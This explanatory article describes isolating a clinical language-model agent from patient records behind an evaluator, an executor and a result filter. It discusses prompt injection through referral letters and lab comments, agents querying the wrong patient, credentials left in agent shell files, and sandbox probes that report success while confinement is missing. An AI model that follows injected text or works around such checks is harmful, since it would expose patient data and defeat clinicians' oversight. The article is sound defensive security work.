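# Separating a clinical language model from patient data and tools with an independent evaluator

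## What is separated from what

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Hospitals use these models for documentation and triage, and some of the systems built on them also look up patients' records, send messages and prepare changes to a chart. These tasks require access to patient data, meaning information about an identifiable person's health (US law calls it protected health information). A developer can give that access to the program that runs the model or withhold it. If the developer withholds it, the model only proposes each read, write or message. An independent evaluator allows or refuses each proposal, and a separate component carries out the ones it allows.

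This design has no standard version. Several groups published similar systems in 2025 and 2026, some for clinics and some for general computing. These systems draw on operating-system ideas that are more than fifty years old.

### An ordinary clinical agent

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps and requests tool calls. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts as agents systems that only keep a memory between steps or divide the work among several modules. Tool use is the property that matters here, because a model reaches a patient's record only through a tool.

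Suppose a kidney specialist types a request to send Mrs Hale's last three potassium results to her family doctor. The program copies the request into the model's input, below the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. This call is for a search of results, and it contains a patient number, the name of the test and a range of dates. The program logs in to the record system with a password it stores for this purpose, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then outputs a second tool call, for a message to the family doctor, and the program sends the message.

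The exchange contains two transactions. A transaction is one proposed read, write or message, together with its arguments, the person it serves and the patient it concerns. A tool call can omit the person and the patient, because it needs only a function and its arguments. The record system receives the agent's password, which is the same for every clinician the agent works for, so the system cannot check that a kidney specialist asked, or that she asked about Mrs Hale. Since the agent has to serve everyone in the clinic, its password also has to open every record that any of them might need.

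### How the model goes wrong

The model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the specialist's request, the potassium results and a scanned referral letter, and no marking can force the model to treat some parts as instructions and others as data. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model wrongly follows text in its input as an instruction.

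*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the text, from indirect injection, where the text arrives in outside material. Injected text in a patient's message is direct if the patient is talking to the model and indirect if a clinician's agent is reading the inbox. Goh and colleagues warn that imported clinical notes and outside documents could carry injected text into a system connected to the health record. The demonstrations they cite for indirect injection used web pages and emails, so the risk from clinical documents is inferred. The inference is a small one because a referral letter enters the model's input the same way an email does.

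Clinical text also makes it easier to confuse data with instructions, because so much of it consists of requests. A referral letter may ask the reader to forward all previous imaging to another hospital. The writer expected a secretary to check before doing so, but an agent may produce the tool call without checking, even though nobody meant any harm.

In SQL injection, an older fault that looks similar, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains that language models have no equivalent because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre as saying that inside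 the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can try to detect injected text, train the model to rank instructions above data, or mark which text is data, but these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

The NCSC prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that an outsider manipulates into using them for the outsider's benefit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing the risk and impact rather than hoping for a fix. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

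An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Agents that query health records translate a clinical request into database code, and Xu and colleagues note that errors in this code can select the wrong group of patients. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), which presents a general design tried on cloud infrastructure, gives two reasons to expect such errors. A model can produce different outputs from the same input, and it often has only part of the relevant context. In the paper's example, a well-formed command to shut down a server hits a critical database because the model inferred the wrong context. The clinical counterpart would be a well-formed request for the results of a different Mrs Hale.

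In all of these cases, the model in the ordinary agent emits a valid tool call, and the program, which has the password, runs it.

### The path of a transaction

The separated design splits the agent into components and takes every transaction through the same five steps in order: propose, evaluate, execute, filter the result, and return it.

The model runs in the reasoning process, an isolated program with no password, no tools and no connection to the record system. It can only propose actions, such as a search for potassium results under Mrs Hale's patient number in response to the specialist's request. The evaluator receives the proposal and adds information the model cannot reliably supply, such as who is at the keyboard and which patient's chart that person has open. It then allows the transaction, refuses it or escalates it to a person. The executor holds the credentials and acts only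 after the evaluator approves. It runs the search as approved and gets back a result, which may well contain more than the task needs, such as a home address or a comment on another illness. A filter removes the surplus, and the rest goes back to the reasoning process as part of the model's input. The message to the family doctor then goes through the same steps from the beginning.

A comment on a laboratory result is text, so a returned result can carry a prompt injection. The design does not depend on anyone noticing the injection, because the evaluator must also approve whatever the model proposes next.

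| Component | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning process | Read the conversation and the filtered results; propose transactions | Log in to the record system, run a tool, or change the evaluator's rules |
| Evaluator | Allow, refuse or escalate a transaction | Carry out a transaction, or vouch for the medicine behind it |
| Executor | Use the credentials for an allowed transaction | Start a transaction, or alter one after approval |
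| Result filter | Remove or mask parts of a result | Take back what the model has already received |

The trusted base is the set of components whose failure would defeat the whole separation. It consists of the evaluator, the executor, the filter and the login system that identifies the clinician, and it does not include the model.

Published systems separate the components somewhat differently. In He and Yu's general design, the model emits a structured "intent" with a justification, and a control plane checks the intent against policy and the true state of the system before anything runs. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), also a general design, puts reasoning and execution in separate processes and treats the model as fully untrusted, however good its safety training. In the clinical workflow that Goh and colleagues propose, an authorisation gate checks each tool call against the model's permitted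 scope, and a clinician or administrator has to approve high-impact actions such as changing a record or starting a referral.

### The older security ideas

Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Operating systems then had 100,000 or more instructions, and nearly all of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so a flaw almost anywhere could expose everything. Anderson also noted that in most systems a service routine could not identify the program that called it, so it could not judge whether the request was proper. A record search has the same defect when its callers use a shared agent password, because it cannot identify which of them made the request.

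Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a running program makes to data, other programs or devices against what the program's user is authorized to do. It also checks the type of reference, so permission to read does not also allow writing. Anderson required the mechanism that implements the monitor to be tamper-proof and always invoked, even for the operating system's own programs. It also had to be small enough for people to analyse and test it and satisfy themselves that it is correct.

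These requirements apply to a clinical evaluator with little change. The model must be unable to edit the rules, and no forgotten tool or maintenance script may reach the record system without going through the evaluator. Keeping the evaluator small is difficult because clinical work is full of exceptions, such as emergencies and cover for absent colleagues, and each one it handles makes it larger and harder to verify.

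Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder named the second requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering earlier checks, because the authority may have changed since. For example, a locum doctor who passed a check in the morning may no longer have authority after their contract ends at noon.

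The same paper contains the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justify this first by the damage that "an accident or error" can do, and mention improper use only afterwards. Least privilege therefore guards against the wrong Mrs Hale as much as against the hostile letter. The paper also gives a reason for Anderson's insistence on smallness. A design error that opens an unwanted path will not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths, so somebody has to find it by inspecting the code line by line.

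Privilege separation put these principles into widely used software. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the server side of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, into two parts. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. For any operation that requires special rights, it sends a request to a privileged monitor, which checks the request, carries it out if the current stage of the session permits it, and returns the result. The server's private signing key never leaves the monitor, so the unprivileged process can request a signature but not the key itself. An executor treats the database password the same way. Fokou cites this work as the precedent for Parallax.

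To separate privileges in OpenSSH, Provos and colleagues changed only about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added some 3,000. About two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, then ran without privilege, and an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. They also reviewed known flaws in OpenSSH and in a compression library it used, including some discovered after they had built the separation, and concluded that it would have contained them. The timings are a poor guide to the speed of a clinical evaluator, which may have to consult other systems before it can decide. The containment result is more relevant because it shows that a boundary can hold against faults its designers did not foresee.

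Some attacks were still possible after the split. An intruder who takes over the unprivileged process can send malformed requests to the monitor to look for a bug in it, or can exhaust the machine's resources. After login, that process runs with the user's ordinary rights, so the intruder gets those too. Similarly, a misled clinical model can still do anything the evaluator would allow in the clinician's session.

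*Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US standards institute NIST as Special Publication 800-207, uses more current terms. A policy decision point decides whether a user or program may access a resource, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. The evaluator corresponds to the decision point. The executor resembles the enforcement point but also performs the transaction itself. NIST calls the area behind the enforcement point the implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and nobody checks them again. NIST advises keeping this zone as small as possible, which for a clinical agent means checking right in front of the record system.

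The separated design is stricter than NIST's approach in one respect, because it checks every transaction. NIST's approach grants access to a resource per session, with renewed checks as policy requires, and allows the evaluation of trust to have happened only "sometime recently". If the whole record system counts as one resource, permission for a session would let a misled model read one chart after another.

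### Prompts, filters and sandboxes

Developers already use several safeguards that are easy to mistake for this separation. The most common is an instruction in the prompt, such as one telling the model never to open the record of a patient who is not under discussion, but the model still has the password. Fokou objects that the model processes the safety instruction and the hostile text through the same mechanism, so whatever misleads the model can also defeat the instruction. Training the model to refuse bad requests has a related weakness, because the model must recognise a request as bad before it can refuse, and an indirect injection works by preventing that recognition.

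Other developers screen the model's input for suspicious wording or its output for harmful content. But the wording of an action seldom shows whether it is harmful. Fokou gives the example of deleting a file, which may be housekeeping or sabotage depending on the file. Similarly, a search for potassium results looks the same whichever Mrs Hale the patient number belongs to. Goh and colleagues keep input screening as one layer among several, which seems right, because screening can reduce the number of bad proposals and the evaluator limits what the rest can do.

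A sandbox is a closed environment in which code that the model has written can run without touching the rest of the machine. It protects the machine, but patient data remain as exposed as before if the agent outside the sandbox still has its record search and messaging tool. Provos and colleagues described an earlier form of this problem. A sandbox around a login server has no access to the server's internal state, so it cannot determine whether a user has logged in successfully and must permit everything that a logged-in user might do. Similarly, a check needs the identities of the requester and the patient to refuse access to the wrong chart, and a sandbox around generated code has neither.

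### The claim to test

The separated design makes a testable claim that a misled model can do only what the evaluator allows, whether a hostile letter misled the model or it simply made a mistake. The claim holds only if the model has no other route to patient data and tools. He and Yu explicitly assume in their formal argument that every change to the system's state goes through the executor. In a clinic, the assumption must also cover reads, because opening the wrong chart is already a disclosure.

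Even if the claim holds in full, it concerns only what the model can reach and do, and the model's advice can still be wrong. The evaluator can establish that the specialist may see Mrs Hale's potassium results and may write to her family doctor, but this does not establish that the letter interprets the results correctly. If the model recommends the wrong dose in its answer on the specialist's screen, it has proposed no transaction for the evaluator to refuse.

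## Removing the model's direct access to systems

The reasoning process should be able to communicate only through a single channel to the evaluator. To set this up, a developer first runs the model's program in its own process, then removes its passwords, blocks its network access and authenticates the remaining channel.

### A separate process

An operating system gives every process its own memory and set of open files. If the model's program runs in one process and the tools run in another, the model's program cannot read a password from the tools' memory or call their functions directly.

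Fokou built OpenParallax, an open-source implementation of Parallax, to demonstrate this split. It is a personal assistant for one user's computer, not a clinical system. A process manager starts an engine process, which starts an agent process. The agent holds the conversation, sends it to the model and receives the output. It forwards any tool call to the engine, which both evaluates and executes it. The agent and engine are connected only by a fixed programming interface, which has no operation for reading or changing the evaluator's rules.

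Fokou acknowledges that the whole separation fails if someone compromises the engine. The engine is a lot of code to trust. According to *Process Model*, a page of OpenParallax's documentation, it also runs a web server and the connections to Telegram, WhatsApp and two other messaging services, with no sandbox around it. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough for people to analyse. A clinic could come closer to that by running the evaluator as a third process without credentials, so that a bug in the code that reads proposals would not expose the record system's password.

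Two processes on one machine can usually open the same files and use the same network, so the operating system has to restrict the agent process. On Linux, OpenParallax uses Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program permanently give up access to files and connections. On macOS, the engine starts the agent under a profile that denies any access it does not list. On Windows, the mechanism can only stop the agent from starting other programs.

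Server deployments often use containers, which give a program its own view of the files and the network. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's kernel. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) describes choosing gVisor for a fleet of agents at a healthcare technology company and reports that it adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20 to 40 per cent to reading a file from start to end. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so users would hardly notice the delay. Maiti does not explain how he measured these figures.

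This kind of isolation stops a misled agent from reaching the host machine or a neighbouring agent's files. But if the agent already has a password and a connection to the record system, isolation does not limit what it does with them.

### No stored credentials

Maiti's fleet is an example of how agents can get access to passwords. Its nine agents ran on virtual machines in Google's cloud. They used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives agents a command line, and Anthropic's Claude models, accessed through an Amazon service called Bedrock. Maiti is vice president of trust at Commure and the founder and chief executive of nFactor Technologies. He does not name the company that ran the agents, but he calls them "our production fleet", so he evidently works for it. He cites no outside audit.

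An audit on 11 March 2026 produced four high-severity findings, all involving credentials in ordinary files. One agent's shell file, which runs whenever a command line opens, contained twelve keys, including a GitHub access token and the Bedrock credentials. Another agent's shell file contained a Bedrock key. Every account on the machine could read two configuration files that stored an agent's credentials. Six of the nine machines had no finding above low severity.

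The company corrected all four faults the same day by deleting the keys from the shell files and tightening the file permissions. Medium-severity findings about credential files scattered through two agents' working folders stayed open. Maiti does not mention issuing new keys. A copied key keeps working until its issuer cancels it, and the company's backups of the old shell files presumably still contained the keys.

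The fleet also had configuration drift, meaning that machines intended to be alike had come to differ. Some ran Node.js 20.0.0 and others 22.22.1, and some lacked security controls that others had. Drift undermines testing because a result for one agent is weak evidence about another. The usual remedy is to build every agent from one reviewed definition. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a general platform that works this way. It keeps each agent's instructions, tools, credentials and limits in version-controlled code and starts each new instance from the current version. Benkovich and Valkov built the platform themselves and publish no measurements of it.

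The auditor in Maiti's fleet was itself an AI agent, with login access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target in the fleet, and suggests replacing it with an ordinary scanner or separating scanning from repairs. The scanner seems the better choice, because finding a key in a file does not require a language model.

Maiti moves all the scattered keys into a credential proxy, a separate container beside the agent's container. The agent sends its request without a key to a local address. The proxy adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the response. An intruder who takes over the agent's container therefore finds no key to copy and use later from another computer.

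The intruder or a misled model can still send requests through the proxy. The proxy limits how many requests the agent sends, how large they are and where they go, but it does not check whether a clinical request is proper. For example, it would forward a search for the wrong Mrs Hale's results. In the separated design's terms, the proxy is an executor with no evaluator in front of it. Agyn has the same gap. It gives a tool's credentials only to the container that runs the tool, but the agent can still call that tool over a local connection.

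It is also unclear how much of Maiti's design was running. He describes 90 days of progressive hardening, but the events he dates span 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March 2026. In that time the company produced three versions of the virtual machine. The first had no firewall, the second had one and stricter file permissions, and the third added logs of outgoing traffic and a filter on the names of outside sites. The proxy, gVisor and the network limits for each agent belong to a later version that Maiti calls the "current migration target", although his abstract describes the architecture as deployed. The audit findings are therefore good evidence that agents accumulate keys even in a fleet that somebody is actively securing, but not of how well the proxy works in daily use.

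### No open network

Even without a key, a misled agent can send out whatever it has already read, so the next measure is a list of permitted destinations. Maiti's target design enforces the list in Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, which blocks and logs any other connection. Research and development agents may reach Anthropic, GitHub and Linear, a project-tracking service. Operations agents may reach Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. Security audit agents may reach the fleet's own machines, Anthropic and a Google Cloud information service.

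A list of approved network destinations prevents the model from following an injected instruction to post query results to an unknown web server. The list needs upkeep because large services keep changing the network addresses behind their names and developers ask for temporary exceptions.

None of these destinations is a patient record system. The fleet belonged to a healthcare company, but the agent types in the lists do development, operations and auditing work. Maiti's threat model includes a misled agent that returns unrestricted patient data from a clinical database. He names row and column restrictions as the missing protection, but his four layers of defence don't include them. The deployment is therefore better evidence about keeping keys from agents than about controlling access to patient records.

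A list of allowed hosts also doesn't restrict who receives a message. Anyone with an account can use Telegram, so permission to reach its server covers a stranger's chat as well as the clinic's own. In the separated design, only the executor should have this permission, and the evaluator checks the recipient before the executor sends a message.

Where the system enforces the list also matters. According to *Process Model*, the OpenParallax agent on Linux can connect only to the engine and the model's host. But the example in *Landlock*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, allows connections by port number and doesn't specify a host. Nearly all encrypted web traffic uses port 443, so a process allowed to use that port for the model's host could also reach other web servers. A firewall outside the process has to limit the port to the model's host.

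OpenClaw now offers a stricter starting point than Maiti's fleet had. According to its documentation, sandbox containers by default have no outside network access, a read-only file system and none of the special rights that Linux can grant to a program. The read-only file system is useful because, as Maiti notes, OpenClaw agents can otherwise edit the files containing their operating instructions.

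### One authenticated channel

The reasoning process has one connection left. If that connection is a local port, any other program on the machine can try to use it, so the evaluator must verify that each proposal comes from the reasoning process.

In OpenParallax, the engine generates a random 128-bit token each time it starts the agent process. It passes the token through the agent's start-up settings and never writes it to disk. The agent presents the token in its first message, and the engine rejects the connection if the token is missing or wrong. Agyn instead gives each instance its own certificate when the instance starts, and both ends of a connection prove their identity before any application code runs. The platform deletes the identity when the instance stops, and an agent can reach only the services that a policy explicitly permits.

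Either method stops another program from posing as the agent, but doesn't protect against a misled model, because the model's proposals still come from the right process and carry the right token.

Like an ordinary agent's shared password, the token identifies a program rather than a clinician. Agyn partly addresses this by starting a new instance for each user and task, so the platform can link each instance to a person. A clinical system could do the same and take the person's identity from the hospital's login system.

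The same precautions are needed when an agent delegates work. In OpenParallax, each child agent has its own process and token, the engine gives it only the tools its parent chose, and its proposals go through the same evaluation. The main agent has more freedom because it starts with no tools and loads descriptions of those it needs inside the agent process, without evaluation. This keeps irrelevant tools out of the model's context, but a misled model can still load them, so the evaluator cannot assume that an unloaded tool is blocked.

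### Start-up probes

Any of these measures can fail without visible signs. A mistyped setting, for example, may leave the agent process with full access to files while the assistant keeps answering questions as usual. Fokou therefore has the agent process test its own confinement at every launch, before it receives any user input or calls the model. The process tries to write a file to the host machine, read a known file there, connect to an unauthorised address and reach the engine process through the system's list of running programs. If any of these attempts succeeds, the system does not start, and the audit log records the result.

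OpenParallax's documentation describes a weaker rule. In *Process Model*, the agent refuses to start if any probe succeeds, but starts with a warning if the operating system offers no sandbox. *Sandbox* goes further and states that the agent "never fails to start because of sandboxing". *Process Isolation* explains that allowing the agent to start without a sandbox was a deliberate choice, because a strict rule would make the program unusable on older systems and on Windows.

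OpenParallax's *Canary Probe Verification* states that a skipped probe does not count against the result. The effect is largest on Windows, where the only probe tries to start another program. If that attempt fails, the agent is given the status "sandboxed" even though it has unrestricted access to files and the network.

| System | Agent's access to files | Agent's access to the network | Probes in the documentation |
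|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Restricted from kernel 5.13 | Restricted from kernel 6.7 | Read a file, write a file, start a program; the pages disagree on whether a network probe exists |
| macOS | Restricted | Engine and model host only | Read a file, write a file, connect to an outside address |
| Windows | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Start a program |

A clinical system should fail closed and treat a skipped probe as a failed one, although starting with a warning may be reasonable for a personal assistant. In practice, this means choosing an operating system that supports every probe. The system also needs a probe that tries to reach the record system directly, because the separation is meant to block that access.

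Another weakness is that the agent process runs the probes, reports the results and decides whether to stop, while the engine's sample code only logs a warning. Injected text cannot influence the probes because they run before the model receives any input, but a faulty or altered agent program could still report success. It would be safer for the engine to run its own check and refuse the connection until the agent passes.

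### A model inside the hospital

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that the radiology department at University Hospital Bonn isolated at the network level. The system runs entirely on one server in the hospital's data centre. Its model, DeepSeek-R1, has open weights, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware.

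The server has three network zones. The first accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network. The second contains the chat software and the model, and has no route to any outside network. The optional third zone allows narrow exceptions, such as a connection to the hospital's login system, each limited to a fixed address. The host machine's firewall enforces these limits, so software inside a container cannot relax them.

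Nowak and colleagues designed for threats unrelated to the model's behaviour. A file of model weights can contain hidden code that runs when the file is loaded, and a downloaded software component can contain malware. Either kind of code may run, but it has no connection over which to send patient data. An intruder who takes over the chat page has no such connection either.

Automated tests try to reach public addresses from inside the containers, compare the firewall's rules with the intended ones, and confirm that the containers shut down if a forbidden outbound connection becomes possible. A separate monitor checks for such connections during operation, so the Bonn system can catch a fault that develops after launch, which Fokou's start-up probes cannot do.

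The system passed all its tests. In a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists in July 2025, the monitor detected no outside connections. The tests are stronger evidence than the pilot, which was small, with at most two simultaneous requests, and Nowak and colleagues report no attempt to attack the system during it. The hospital's data protection and information security officers approved the system for identifiable patient data, and it is now an official service for more than 10,000 employees. The data protection officer required the hospital to delete chats within 30 days, because stored conversations create a new collection of patient data.

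The Bonn system has a much stricter network and runs a much simpler program than Maiti's design. Maiti's agents must reach several outside services to work, but the Bonn system only answers questions about text that a radiologist supplies, so it can block almost all outbound traffic.

Nowak and colleagues suggest that the same design could later confine agents. They also suggest that an agent which works only with internal clinical databases "processes trusted data", which would lower the risk of prompt injection. This second claim is doubtful because hospital databases also contain referral letters and other text written by outsiders.

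Blocking outbound traffic would also not prevent an agent's mistakes inside the hospital. Suppose a Bonn-style agent could search patient records and opened the chart of a different Mrs Hale. No data would leave the hospital and no firewall rule would apply, so the agent would still need an evaluator.

### A hosted model

Many clinics cannot run a large model themselves. The Bonn server needed eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each for its pilot model, although Nowak and colleagues note that newer, smaller models can fit on one. Clinics can instead use a hosted model, but it runs on the provider's computers, so the prompt leaves the hospital. If the evaluator approves a search for Mrs Hale's potassium results and the executor returns them to the reasoning process, the next request to the model includes them. The provider then receives the results even if the evaluator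 refuses every outgoing message. Nowak and colleagues give this as the reason hospitals in many countries do not permit outside language model services for clinical data.

A hosted model also gives the reasoning process a second route for sending data out. Fokou describes an agent process that can connect only to the engine and the model's host, but the connection to the host is a permanent link to the internet. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in supercomputing centres in *Attestation is All You Need*. Traffic to the model's provider is encrypted and permitted, so a network monitor cannot distinguish an ordinary prompt from one containing data the agent should not send.

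A developer can restore the single exit by moving model calls into the trusted base. The reasoning process then sends its prompt over the local channel, and a trusted component adds the key, sets the provider's address and records what was sent. Maiti's credential proxy already handles calls to Anthropic this way, except that it doesn't record what was sent. NVIDIA's documentation for a general agent sandbox also shows a separate router for model calls beside a policy engine. With this component, the hospital controls which provider and account receive the prompt, and it can inspect the text before encryption.

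Some providers host the agent as well as the model. In one arrangement that OpenAI documents, the customer runs the executor on its own computers. The executor opens an outbound connection to OpenAI's service and uses it to receive commands and return results. A hospital that used this arrangement would have to place its evaluator on its own side of the connection, between the incoming commands and the executor. Every result the executor returned would leave the hospital, so the result filter would have to run before the results reached the connection.

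## Limiting the patient data the model sees

A developer cannot take back a result once the model, or the provider of a hosted model, has received it. The developer therefore has to decide both whether to allow a transaction and how much data its result may contain.

The model cannot disclose data it never received or follow instructions injected into text it never read. Some tasks can be done just as well when the data is withheld. To send Mrs Hale's last three potassium results to her family doctor, the model has to propose a search and a message, but the executor could copy the results into the message without showing them to the model. If the specialist also wants a sentence about the trend, the model needs the three values and their dates, but not Mrs Hale's address.

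### Levels of exposure

| The model receives | Clinical tasks that remain possible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only the schema, meaning the names of tables and fields | Writing queries for patient counts, worklists and audits that a person then reads | The model cannot check a result or choose its next step from it |
| Results that local code computes | Answering questions about averages, trends and thresholds | The model has no clinical narrative and only the calculations that developers prepared |
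| Pseudonymised records | Summarising an illness, checking drug combinations, drafting a letter that the executor addresses | Unusual clinical facts can still identify the patient |
| Selected passages | Answering a specific question, such as why a doctor stopped a drug | The search may miss a passage that matters |
| The full chart | Writing discharge summaries, looking for overlooked findings | The model receives the most patient data and the most text that could mislead it |

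The order of these levels is approximate, because one referral letter can reveal more about a person than a year of pseudonymised blood results. A system can also combine levels, for example by searching a chart for relevant passages and replacing the names in them before sending them to the model.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a database agent in which a model works from the schema to write a query and the code that analyses the result. No model reads the rows, so injected text in the database never reaches one, but the agent cannot judge whether the data answer the question. In a hospital, a count of patients with high potassium might come back as zero because the laboratory files the test under another name. The model would not detect the error, so the person reading the count would have to.

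### Glucose readings that stay on the device

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), worn by people with diabetes, measures glucose about every five minutes. In *If Only My CGM Could Speak*, Cui, Emami and colleagues (2026) built CGM-Agent to answer wearers' questions about their own readings, such as how weekdays compare with weekends. The model works only with results computed from those readings.

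The model first checks whether glucose data can answer the question. It then replaces vague wording with exact terms, so "how's my sugar" becomes a request for mean glucose and "last weekend" becomes two dates. Next it selects a function from a fixed Python toolkit and fills in the arguments. The function runs on the user's device against the raw readings. The model receives only the output, for example that glucose stayed in the target range 72 per cent of the time over four days, and uses it to write the answer.

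To test this, Cui and colleagues prepared 4,180 questions about the records of 19 people from two public datasets. They generated 2,470 from templates and the other 1,710 by varying the people, dates and thresholds in 30 questions that three CGM users had asked in interviews. The toolkit supplied the correct answers, and a model's number had to be within 1 per cent of the correct one.

Three of the six models, including the cheaper GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash, gave the right number for 94 per cent of the template questions. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best on the answerable questions from users, with 88 per cent correct. Cui and colleagues attribute most errors to ambiguous wording, such as which hours "this afternoon" covers, rather than to the calculations. The open-weights model Llama-4 Maverick scored 75 per cent on the template questions but 44 per cent on the users' questions. The scores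 are somewhat uncertain because Gemini 3.0 Pro judged the answers, including its own, and the researchers checked only 40 of its judgements by hand.

The evidence for privacy is weaker than the evidence for accuracy. The model receives results such as a person's average glucose, which is personal health data, although Cui and colleagues state that personal health data never leave the device. The model also receives the user's question, and someone who asks about splitting insulin doses probably takes insulin. In one of the paper's examples, a function returns a rise of 30.6 mg/dL between 09:37 and 09:52 on 29 August 2021. This is the difference between two readings, with exact times, although the paper relies on the low time resolution of its results to protect users from re-identification. The main experiments did not test whether someone could identify a user or reconstruct readings from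 one answer or from many permitted queries.

A stricter toolkit could reject periods shorter than a day and leave out clock times. It could not then answer many questions about meals, one of the topics the interviewed users wanted to know about.

### Queries that the model writes

MedCP lets the model write database queries, which gives it more freedom than picking from prepared functions, as in CGM-Agent. Bellucci, Gu and colleagues built MedCP at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for research on the de-identified records of more than six million patients, and describe it in *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* (2026). The records follow OMOP, a published standard layout for research databases, so the schema reveals nothing about any patient.

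MedCP offers the model four tools. Two list the clinical tables and query them. The other two do the same for SPOKE, a large graph of known relations between genes, diseases, drugs and other biomedical entities. The tools run on the researcher's computer inside the health system's network and log each query. The credentials they use are stored on that computer, and the model never receives them.

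Three layers keep the model from changing data. The model's instructions are to generate only read queries. The MedCP server then checks that the text of each query begins with a read command and contains no commands such as INSERT or DELETE. The database account also has read-only rights. This last layer is the strongest, because a model can ignore an instruction and a text check can miss an unusual command, but the database rejects any write from a read-only account.

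All three layers restrict writing, but none restricts which patients a query covers or how many rows it returns. Bellucci and colleagues describe the results as minimal, but the query tool returns whatever rows the query selects, and they warn that results above about one megabyte may be too large for the model to take in. UCSF therefore protects patients mainly by removing the identifiers before MedCP can reach the data. It also routes the model's traffic through its own gateway, under a contract with the providers. If a hospital connected the same tools to its live record system, the model could read any patient's rows, so the evaluator would have to check the scope of each query as well as its type.

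Bellucci and colleagues tested MedCP on 100 research questions of increasing difficulty, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each with and without the SPOKE graph. A physician and a bioinformatician scored every answer from 0 (incorrect or misleading) to 2 (fully correct). GPT-5.5 averaged 1.27 with the graph and 1.05 without it, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.02 with it and 0.84 without. On the harder half of the questions, GPT-5.5 averaged only 1.00 with the graph and Claude Opus 4.8 only 0.49.

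Typical errors were wrong time windows, wrong denominators and misclassified outcomes. In one answer that scored 0, GPT-5.5 mishandled potassium units and worked from truncated data. A check for write commands would allow all of these queries, because their errors affect the research results and not the database. MedCP saves each query with its answer, so an expert who reviews the query can find the error and run a corrected version.

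With that supervision, a model can do quite demanding work without seeing names or free-text notes. The researchers used MedCP to repeat an earlier UCSF study of two multiple sclerosis drugs, rituximab and ocrelizumab. The rate of hospital admission with rituximab was 2.27 times the rate with ocrelizumab in the earlier study and 1.94 times in the repeat.

### Chart content at the point of care

A doctor with a question about one patient usually needs that patient's notes. Stanford Health Care launched ChatEHR for such questions in the summer of 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), staff open a chat window inside Epic, the hospital's record software, and ask about a patient's chart in ordinary language. They can first restrict the chat to certain dates and sources, so the model may receive anything from selected parts of the chart to most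 of it.

The chat receives the user's login and the current patient from the record system. A server receives the question, and a data service fetches current chart content through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. An earlier version used a reporting database that updated only overnight, so its data was too old for clinical decisions. For speed, the system divides the content among simultaneous model calls, with separate calls for areas such as medications, laboratory results and procedures. All calls go through a hospital-run gateway that handles authorisation and logging for every model provider.

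Taking over the kidney specialist's login addresses the ordinary agent's shared-password problem, because the record system can check whether that specialist may open the chart. Restricting access to the current patient adds a second limit, but only if a server enforces it on every read. If the system merely mentioned the patient in the prompt, a misled model could still request the chart of another Mrs Hale. The Stanford HAI article does not describe this check or give figures for accuracy, use or attempted misuse. ChatEHR is evidence that a large hospital considers this level of exposure workable, but the article does not establish how safe it has been.

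### The "minimum necessary" standard

US law also limits how much patient data an organisation may use. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health care providers that bill electronically, health insurers, and contractors that handle patient data for them. Section 164.502(b) of the rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit patient data to the minimum necessary for the purpose when they use the data internally, disclose them or request them from another covered organisation. For internal use, a hospital must decide which staff roles need which categories of data.

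The standard does not apply when an organisation discloses data to a health care provider for treatment, or when a provider requests data for treatment. It also does not apply to disclosures to the patient, to uses that the patient has authorised in the required form, or to uses and disclosures that other laws require.

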